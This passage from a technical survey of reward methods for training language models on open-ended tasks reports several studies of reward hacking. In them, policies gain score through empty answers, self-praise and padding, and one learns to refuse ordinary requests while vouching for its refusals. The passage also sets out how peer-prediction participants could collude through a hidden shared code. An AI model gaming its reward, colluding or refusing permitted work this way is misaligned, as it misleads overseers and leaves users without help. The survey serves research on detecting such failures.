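The plain reward is highest for "blue", but TCER is highest for "pewter" because the specialist uses that word ten times as often as the generalist does. TCER doesn't reward rare words in general, since "loud" scores even lower than it does under the plain reward.

Even with the correction, the policy would still earn the most reward by writing the same word every time, which would now be "pewter". In training, entropy still fell with TCER, though more slowly than with plain confidence. A longer run might replace common phrases with a new set of mannerisms.

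The reward for a whole answer is the average over its tokens. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 1,000 steps with GRPO and tested it on several kinds of writing:

| Training | Long texts (LongBench-Write) | Creative text (HelloBench) | Academic and engineering (WritingBench) | Literature and arts (WritingBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 76.3 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| Imitating good samples | 83.1 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
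| Imitation, then plain confidence | 84.5 | 84.7 | 72.6 | 64.6 |
| Imitation, then TCER | 86.3 | 86.4 | 72.7 | 67.8 |

Imitation gave most of the improvement. On literature and arts, it added 9.1 points, plain confidence added another 1.5, and TCER added 3.2 more. On academic writing, plain confidence did almost as well as TCER, perhaps because standard phrasing does less harm in a report than in a story. With DeepWriter-8B, a model already trained for writing, plain confidence lowered the literature score from 70.6 to 69.6, while TCER raised it to 74.2.

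Both parts of the reward were necessary. The first model's literature score fell to 60.1 with only the correction term, which was lower than its score with imitation alone. The score was 62.7 without the factor that shrinks the correction for likely words.

TCER removes the judge from training but still uses references. It depends on the specialist, which needs thousands of good texts to imitate, so a developer with few good samples would have trouble using the method. Wang and colleagues also add the dataset's own text for each prompt to the eight answers in the GRPO group. If that text has a high reward, it raises the group's average, so an answer must score higher to gain probability. Leaving the text out lowered the literature score only from 67.8 to 66.6, so the method can work without this second use of references.

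Language models also did all the scoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded LongBench-Write and WritingBench, and GPT-4o graded HelloBench. In a separate check, three models marked the best sentences in 10,000 texts. Selecting the same number of sentences by reward recovered 20.7% of the marked ones with plain confidence and 35.8% with TCER. TCER therefore agrees more closely with these models' judgments of good writing, but no people compared the texts. Model judges sometimes prefer AI-written text to an expert's, so readers might not see the same improvement.

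## Training experiments that compare answers with one another

Some methods compare answers to the same prompt and base the reward on the comparison. Voting and confidence rewards do not involve judging which of two answers is better.

### From pairwise wins to rewards

Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERL*, argue that people and language models compare two answers more reliably than they score one. A judge that scores answers in separate calls may be stricter on the second, making it look worse than it is. When the judge reads both together, its strictness applies to both and doesn't affect the comparison.

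Suppose a judge compares four answers, W, X, Y and Z, in all six possible pairs. The wins below follow an illustration by Ou and colleagues, and the last column applies the GRPO formula:

| Answer | Beats | Share of comparisons won | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | X and Y | 2/3 | +1 |
| X | Y and Z | 2/3 | +1 |
| Y | Z | 1/3 | −1 |
| Z | W | 1/3 | −1 |

These verdicts contain a cycle (W beats X, X beats Z and Z beats W), but counting wins still gives a usable reward. Without a cycle, the shares of wins would be 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. *ArenaRL* (2026) computes the same rewards from a ranking as $1 - \text{rank}/(N-1)$, where the best of $N$ answers has rank 0.

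The average share of wins is one half in every group, however good the answers are, so developers can't use the reward to track progress. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which uses rubrics and has answers compete in small groups, relies on separate tests for this reason. After one pass through the data, its best setting scored six points higher than training that compared every pair, and it used fewer comparisons.

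### Models that judge their own answers

Much of this work began with *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan and colleagues. The model writes several answers to a prompt and scores each one itself. DPO then trains it on pairs of answers built from those scores, and the improved model repeats the process. Ou and colleagues point out that the method needs supervised training first, that its scoring depends on well-written standards, and that the loop doesn't train the model to judge better. Meta-Rewarding, a follow-up from the same year, also trains the model's judging.

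SERL replaces the scores with comparisons. For each prompt, the model writes four answers and then judges each of the six pairs four times, which gives 24 verdicts. An answer's reward is its share of wins. Each verdict also earns a reward, which depends on whether it agrees with the overall result:

$$R_J = \mathrm{sign}\big(R_A(\text{winner}) - R_A(\text{loser})\big)$$

Here $R_A$ is an answer's reward. A verdict gets +1 if the answer it picked also did better overall, −1 if that answer did worse, and 0 if the two answers tied. GRPO trains the model on its answers and verdicts together.

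Two safeguards limit the biases of a model that judges its own answers. The first swaps the order of the answers in half of the verdicts on each pair. A judge that always picks the first answer then gives each answer two wins out of four, so its preference has almost no effect. The second counts a comparison only if the winner is between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the loser, and gives shorter winners more credit. A 90-word answer that beats a 100-word one earns 1.11 wins, while a 100-word answer that beats a 90-word one earns 0.9. Without the length rule, the model's summaries soon grew past 1,000 tokens on average, but with it they stayed at around 600.

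Neither safeguard corrects a judge's bad preferences. A judge that always preferred answers ending in "This meets every requirement" would be perfectly consistent and would earn the full reward for judging. Like majority voting, SERL can strengthen a mistake that the model makes consistently.

Ou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several methods that use no outside reward, and tested the results on AlpacaEval:

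| Training | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 55.1% |
| Self-Rewarding, without its supervised stage | 51.3% | 53.7% |
| A confidence reward | 52.1% | 51.8% |
| Online DPO with self-judging | 54.1% | 59.7% |
| Meta-Rewarding, without its supervised stage | 54.7% | 55.9% |
| SERL without the reward for verdicts | 54.5% | 65.5% |
| SERL without swapping the order | 54.0% | 63.3% |
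| SERL | 59.9% | 69.9% |

Self-Rewarding did no better than the untrained model, but this rerun omitted the supervised stage the original method relies on. SERL's advantage was smaller in creative writing. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-4o preferred SERL's stories to the untrained model's 61.5% of the time, but to online DPO's only 50.5%. SERL won 99% of summary comparisons against a model trained with ROUGE as the reward, but that model's summaries were only a fifth as long as SERL's, which probably explains much of the gap.

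SERL's training lasted only a few dozen steps, and language models did all the grading. The results therefore show that a model can improve over a short run by comparing its own answers, but not how long it can keep improving without an outside check.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, do give the judge an outside check. Their training batches mix mathematics and coding problems with known answers, open-ended prompts, and sets of answers that people or other models have already ranked. On the ranked sets, the model scores all the answers and earns a reward for putting them in the right order. The reward is Kendall's tau:

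$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the model gets one of the six pairs among four answers wrong, its reward is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. For the first 100 steps, it trains only on the ranked sets and the problems with known answers. After that, it also trains on open-ended prompts. It writes eight answers to each of these prompts, reads them all at once and gives them scores, which are used as the rewards.

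Starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, URPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 41.6 to 44.8. Training against a separate judge of the same kind raised it to 42.2, and training against an ordinary scoring model lowered it to 36.4. The best URPO judges also beat the separate judge on RewardBench, scoring about 85 against 83.6, although the headline scores for writing and judging come from runs trained on different data mixtures.

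Without preference data, training raised the model's RewardBench score only from 57.2 to 62.4. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model cannot become a reliable judge from its own rewards alone. SERL may have managed without preference data because its starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, and so had probably learned from human preferences.

### Comparing each answer with fixed anchors

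*Tournament Style RL*, presented at ICML 2026, compares the policy's answers with a fixed set of answers instead of with one another. Before training, the developers collect a few answers of varying quality, called anchors, and rank them. The method then compares each new answer with every anchor, and the answer's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins. The anchors are reference answers, so this method is not reference-free.

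Anchors of varying quality let the policy's answers earn different rewards. One answer might beat two of the five anchors and another three, for rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. If all five were excellent, a weak policy would lose every comparison and GRPO would have no reward differences to learn from. Because the anchors stay fixed, a rising average reward also means that the answers are improving by the judge's assessment, at least until they beat all five anchors and the rewards no longer differ. *Tournament Style RL* reports clearly better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed.

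*RRC* (2026) samples its anchors from a reference policy, so they need not come from people or a stronger model, and their quality does not shift as the trained policy changes. With 16 answers and four anchors, comparing each answer with each anchor takes 64 comparisons, while comparing every pair of answers takes 120.

Anchors may also slow reward hacking. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained models for empathetic conversation and tested two rewards based on the same preference reward model. When the reward was the raw score, reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples. The problem was smaller when the reward was the predicted probability that the answer was better than a fixed reference. If that probability comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, the reference can only shrink the extra reward for a very high score, leaving the order of the answers to a prompt unchanged. An answer four points above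 the reference gets 0.98, and one eight points above it gets 0.9997. Part of the benefit may therefore come from capping the reward, which a developer could do without any reference.

### How peer prediction works

Peer prediction comes from economics, where researchers designed it to reward honest reports that nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, does not judge the answers but only predicts them:

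1. The expert reads the question and estimates how likely it is that participant $t$ would write the answer $A_t$.
2. It then reads the answer $A_s$ from participant $s$ and estimates the probability of $A_t$ again.
3. Participant $s$ earns the increase in the log-probability.
4. The procedure repeats for every pair of participants and every expert.

With $P_j$ for the probabilities from expert $j$, the total score is

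$$S_s = \sum_{t \ne s}\sum_j \log \frac{P_j(A_t \mid A_s)}{P_j(A_t)}$$

In practice, the expert first sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn their habits.

Suppose two participants must say whether a pair of drugs is safe together. The two possibilities are equally likely, and each participant privately reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. If both report honestly, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Before reading the first answer, the expert gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.5 for the second participant. After reading "unsafe", it raises this to 0.68. The first participant earns log(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, when the answers match and log(0.32/0.5), or −0.45, when they differ. If the second participant is honest and the expert takes the answers at face value, the first one earns on average:

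| First participant's strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reports its own conclusion | +0.07 |
| Says only to ask a pharmacist | 0 |
| Always says "unsafe", or picks at random | −0.07 |
| Reports the opposite of its conclusion | −0.21 |

The general proof first shows that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. When everyone else is honest, the honest score minus the score for any other strategy is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. The proof then shows that no other equilibrium scores higher. The average honest score for each pair equals the mutual information between the two answers, and by the data-processing inequality, participants cannot increase this by distorting their answers.

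However, another equilibrium can give the same reward. If both participants always reversed their conclusions and the expert knew it, they would still receive 0.07. "Honest" also only means that a participant reports what it believes, so a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest when it says so.

The proof assumes that the participants and the expert start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, that the expert reports its probabilities faithfully, and that each participant bases its answer only on its own conclusion. Qiu and colleagues relax the first assumption in a second theorem, which lets beliefs differ if there are enough participants and experts. A sufficient number of each is

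$$\frac{16V}{\epsilon}\,\log\left(\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}+\frac{V}{\epsilon}\right)$$

$V$ is the sum of a limit on how strongly answers are related and a limit on how much beliefs differ, $\epsilon$ is the most a participant could gain by lying, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. With $V=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, a question with four options needs about 720 participants and as many experts. Free text of up to about 1,000 characters needs around 800,000 of each. The experiments used only a handful, so their results have to be judged without the guarantee.

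### Peer prediction in practice

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains and removed the answer options, so models had to reply in free text. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model served as the expert. The larger models tended to get higher scores, which suggests that a weak expert can rank models much stronger than itself.

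Across domains, peer prediction scores correlated with accuracy at 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging for open-ended tasks, which resemble the humanities more than mathematics.

Peer prediction was also weaker at picking out correct individual answers. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the best correlation between its scores and correctness was 0.19, with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16. A 7-billion-parameter judge that graded the answers directly reached 0.24.

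Peer prediction did better at detecting deliberate deception. The researchers told some participants to give false but convincing answers. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who hears from an informant. A weak juror has to rely on the informant more than a juror who can work out the answer alone, so honest information helps the weak juror more and false information does more damage. The pattern was uneven, though. With 7-billion-parameter Qwen participants, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 77% of questions when the expert had 1.5 billion parameters, but on only 44% when it had 3 billion.

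For the training experiment, the researchers first damaged Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters to compute the scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from a judge with either 135 million or 7 billion parameters. Training with peer prediction barely changed models that had not been damaged.

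### Shared errors and collusion

The main objection to peer prediction is that answers can predict one another for reasons unrelated to the truth. Models trained on similar text share many mistakes. If three of four participants believe Australia's capital is Sydney, an answer of "Sydney" helps the expert predict the others, and "Canberra" may mislead it. The theory doesn't rule this out, because it concerns whether participants report their beliefs honestly, not whether those beliefs are correct.

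Participants can also raise their scores by colluding. Suppose two of them secretly choose the same random word out of 1,000 for each question and add it to their answers. The expert can't predict the word in advance, but it can do so easily after reading one of the answers. This adds log(1,000), or about 6.9, to each score, roughly 100 times the honest participant's score in the drug example. A fixed catchphrase would add almost nothing, because the expert could already predict it from the earlier examples. The proof rules out collusion by assuming that participants act separately, but copies of one policy share their weights and could gradually develop a shared code during training.

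Qiu and colleagues tested a simpler case by varying how many of four Llama participants were deceptive. With the 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but deceptive participants scored higher once there were two of them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher unless three of the four were deceptive, when results were mixed. The method still worked best with weak experts when equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families took part, so it evidently does more than reward similarity to the majority. However, the participants did not coordinate their lies, and none had trained for long against the reward.

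Peer prediction needs no references, rubrics or labels, but the participants' errors must be reasonably independent, and the participants must not have learned to exploit the expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers.

### Asking whether two answers share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, measure the shared information without using token probabilities. They show a language model pairs of answers and ask whether both are about the same source, such as a document to summarise. Half of the job is to recognise real pairs, and the other half is to reject pairs from different sources. The score is

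$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of real pairs that the model accepts and FPR is the share of mismatched pairs that it accepts. If it accepts 80% of the former and 30% of the latter, the score is 0.5. This is a lower bound on a form of mutual information based on total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

That limited range makes the score easier to certify. Robertson and Koyejo prove that, without assumptions about how the answers are distributed, at most $\log(2kN^2)$ of ordinary mutual information can be certified from $N$ pairs, with a small probability of error that depends on $k$. With 100 pairs and $k=10$, the limit is about 12.2, however much information the answers share. For the total variation form, the limit is $1-1/(2kN^2)$, which is almost the maximum.

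Robertson and Koyejo tested the score for evaluation, not training, by altering answers in ten domains to try to fool the evaluator. The score still separated faithful from problematic answers with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for ordinary judges.

The question about sources has the same weakness as backward inference. Two replies that name Sydney and Canberra are plainly about the same question, as are a dull essay and a brilliant one on the same subject. Robertson and Koyejo say the score indicates how much information an answer preserves, and acknowledge that participants could cheat by adding shared but unhelpful content. The score therefore suits summaries and translations, where preserving information is most of the task.

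Small samples also limit such guarantees. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) prove that no useful mutual-information reward can be exactly right on average with a fixed number of three or fewer pairs of reports. They assume that each participant follows the same strategy on every task, which would not hold for a policy that gives honest answers about chemistry but evasive ones about law.

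### Running one model repeatedly

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, September 2026) is a theoretical paper that uses one model instead of several participants. The model answers the same task more than once, and a critic decides which answers count as the same.

In the simpler of two versions, the model answers a task twice. If the answers differ, the reward is −1. If they match, the model answers other randomly chosen tasks until one of those answers matches as well, and the reward is the number of tasks this took, minus 1. Suppose the model's first answer is one it gives 60% of the time on this task and 10% of the time across all tasks. The second answer matches with a probability of 0.6, and the search takes ten tasks on average, so the expected reward is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If the model always replied "Please check with your pharmacist first" on this task, and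 gave that reply on half of all tasks, the expected reward would be only 1, whereas majority voting would give this empty reply the highest possible score.

The average reward equals a form of mutual information between the task and the answer. As with peer prediction, a model that makes a consistent error scores well, for example by always naming Sydney when asked for Australia's capital and rarely naming it otherwise. The critic must also sort all answers into clear-cut types. Two essays almost never match word for word, so a strict critic could keep the model running for a very long time, while a loose one ignores differences that matter. Robertson's method needs neither labels nor peers, but it relies on the critic to define "the same answer".

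### A critic that looks for one flaw

Adversarial rewards use comparison differently, by training a critic against the policy. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, start from the idea that a good answer should meet every relevant criterion, so its reward should equal its result on the worst one. Checking every criterion is expensive. RLAC instead trains a critic to name the single criterion that an answer is most likely to fail:

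$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi_c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y, c)\big], \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; c \sim \pi_c(\cdot \mid x, y)$$

$R$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. In a biography of Michael Jackson, for example, the critic might pick out one date as probably wrong, and an external validator then checks it against Wikipedia. If the date is wrong, the critic earns the point. Otherwise the policy does. Both models train on the results, so the critic has to find new weaknesses as the policy fixes old ones.

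RLAC raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact in every biography gave 86.7% and took 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. A preference reward model reached only 72.3%. RLAC also worked on code, where its critic proposes test cases that a program might fail.

Tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, show what the method depends on:

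| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Critic that does not learn | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Full RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The policy trained against a fixed critic had the highest share of correct facts, but partly because it stated fewer facts. The method was useless when the verdicts were random. RLAC needs no list of criteria in advance, but it needs a reliable way to check each fault the critic claims to find. Wikipedia serves as the reference for biographies, but no comparable source can confirm that a story's ending is weak. Without one, a critic could win by inventing faults. Wu and colleagues expect the approach to extend to stories, but they tested it only on facts and code.

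### Telling model answers from human ones

A critic can also learn to tell the policy's answers from human ones, which removes the need for a validator. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 technique for producing images. The critic, called a discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a person wrote an answer, and the policy earns more when the discriminator takes its answer for human writing. If $p_h$ is the distribution of human answers, a perfect discriminator gives

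$$D = \frac{p_h(y \mid x)}{p_h(y \mid x)+\pi(y \mid x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log\frac{p_h(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

If the second expression is the reward, the policy's average reward is highest when it writes with the same variety as people. Suppose people use three openings for a story 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A policy that matches these proportions averages 0, while one that always uses the first opening averages −0.69. The confidence reward discussed earlier scored the second policy higher. The discriminator has to keep learning, because if it stops, it will always give the same answers the highest scores, like any other fixed scorer.

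This reward needs human demonstrations, ideally several for each kind of prompt, but not a new one for each answer the discriminator scores. It also makes human writing the goal, so the policy earns reward for imitating any bad medical advice in the demonstrations. The discriminator may also rely on superficial differences, such as typing errors or list formatting, which the policy can copy to earn reward without writing any better.

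## Tests of how each reward is exploited during training

To detect reward hacking, researchers compare the reward with a second measure of quality that the policy is not trained on. In mathematics, this can be agreement with the known answer. For open-ended tasks, it is usually a score from a stronger model, which has its own weaknesses.

### Over-optimised reward models

The standard experiment on preference reward models comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters determined the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these preferences, optimised policies against those models, and tracked the gold model's scores for the policies' answers.

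The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, the gold score followed these curves for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast further optimisation reduces it. For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, choosing the best of 16 answers gives a gold score of 0.99 and the best of 1,000 gives 1.25, but the best of 60,000 gives 1.16. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

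Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it also over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

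*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once $K$ passes $\log M$ (up to constant factors), moving the policy further brings no benefit. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by less than 10%, so collecting more data is a slow remedy. Because a model supplies the gold scores in these experiments, they cannot detect biases that the gold model shares with the reward models trained on its choices.

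### Judges that see only the question and the answer

Mathematics problems make a judge's mistakes easy to count. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen models with GRPO on school problems, using judges that saw each solution but no reference. These are the results after 150 steps for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which started at 33% accuracy:

| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after training |
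|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% |

Better judges lowered the policy's accuracy less, but none clearly raised it. Training on the known answers did not clearly help this policy either, though it raised a larger policy's accuracy by five points. Flaws in the judges therefore explain the falls in accuracy better than they explain the lack of gains. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

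Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model using its own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while only 20% were correct. The share of wrong answers accepted by a panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, also rose from 44% to 65%. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, a fourth judge outside the panel also accepted wrong answers more often.

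The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. A judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, while a judge that first committed to an answer accepted 1.2%. If the judge works independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its error rate. This judge could solve 93% of the problems, which puts that limit at 7%. On programming tasks, the method made a weak judge worse, much as self-written references misled GPT-4o on questions it could not answer. The method also requires a final answer to compare, which essays do not have.

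Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Qwen3 judges of several sizes to predict the scores that a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, gives to responses to open-ended requests. They then trained policies to maximize these judges' scores. When the judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell sharply. Larger judges only delayed this. Prompt-specific rubrics improved a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b but did not stop policies from exploiting it.

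A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text vouching for the refusal. The researchers discovered this when they read the answers. Until then, reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem, because scores from a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, kept rising too. Rewriting the stronger judge's instructions to target this trick did not help. GPT-4.1, judging a different benchmark, also preferred this policy to a Gemini model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A second judge, even a stronger one from another developer, can therefore miss a failure that a person would notice after reading a few answers.

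### Which flaws a policy finds

Besides favouring length, judges can reward flattery, a fault best known from a 2025 version of GPT-4o. Ordinary training mixes such biases together, so *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) added them one at a time. A judge scored answers against a rubric, and each answer with a chosen feature received a bonus of 0.5. Tracking the rubric score alone showed when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

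The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset. On a set of instruction-following prompts, it began to exploit the bonus for certain words at about step 116, for a preferred format at step 301 and for self-praise at step 478. It learned to exploit a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers, since training then reinforced both together. On medical prompts, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without a bonus and 42.8 before training. On Arena-Hard, some of the hacked policies scored as well as the others, so a general benchmark may not reveal the exploitation.

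A reference does not remove every such flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that judges comparing mathematical answers with a reference can give credit to answers with almost no content, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. One judge accepted two such answers on more than 60% of problems.

But a flaw in the judge affects training only if the policy happens to trigger it. Lyu and colleagues predict which flaw a policy will exploit first from the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

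$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

The exposure of a flaw is $N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$, where $N$ is the number of answers per step, $\hat{p}$ is how often the policy writes a given kind of empty answer, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a kind that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, while one written 0.5% of the time and accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. In all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first flaw exploited in only six of them.

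The researchers had fine-tuned the policy to produce the empty answers, because the original policy wrote them only 19 times in 174,760 responses. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only one rewarded. If one answer in a group of eight earns a reward, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, but if six do, each gets only 0.58.

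### Credit that stronger graders reject

Even with a rubric, a grader must decide whether an answer meets each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated the grader's mistakes from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, each with its own rubric. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the grading, but its judgments were not used as rewards.

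Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by rubric weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N^{(t)}_{i,k}\, J^{(t)}_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N^{(t)}_{i,k}}$$

For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, $w$ is the weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the grader newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the first, the rate is 5/10, or 50%.

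| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

Requiring a unanimous rejection makes this a cautious estimate, but the rate can rise because the policy runs out of real improvements, even if the number of mistaken credits stays the same. HealthBench scores suggest that quality also got worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it reached 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation under GPT-4o-mini.

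The mistaken credits fell into three groups of similar size. The grader gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it inferred something the answer never stated, or when the answer made a related point instead of the required one. For example, a grader might credit "mention your medicines to the pharmacist" as a warning about bleeding. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions for both models.

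Checking every criterion with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's probabilities. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers become under the policy when the rubric is removed. This gap shrank while the panel's scores improved and stopped shrinking at about the time those scores peaked. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising until the end of training and gave no sign that the panel's scores had peaked.

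### Rubrics that mostly reward inclusion

The central result of the study concerns the medical run with the strong grader, where mistaken credits were least common. The panel compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's in two ways. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The judges working without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

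| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by concentrating on what an answer should include. Criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms" carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is easier than listing every false or irrelevant statement a model might add, which is impossible. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalising criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

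This explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not test it by changing the balance of a rubric and training again. When answers to a prompt met more inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not rise. The policy may therefore have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. Three false statements in a long answer can still be worse for a patient than one in a short answer.

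### Whether the rubric-free judges are a fair arbiter

The judges without rubrics still had written instructions, which named five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to count false claims. An answer with five or more errors was to get the lowest mark for correctness, regardless of length. These instructions are close to a short generic rubric, and they penalise what the policy had learned to do. A judge asked only which answer was more helpful might have rated the trained model more highly.

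However, these judges preferred the shorter answers, despite the usual bias towards longer ones. All three reached the same overall verdict, and the researchers swapped the order of the answers to cancel any preference for the first. The judges may still make the same mistakes as each other, as Zhou's panel did.

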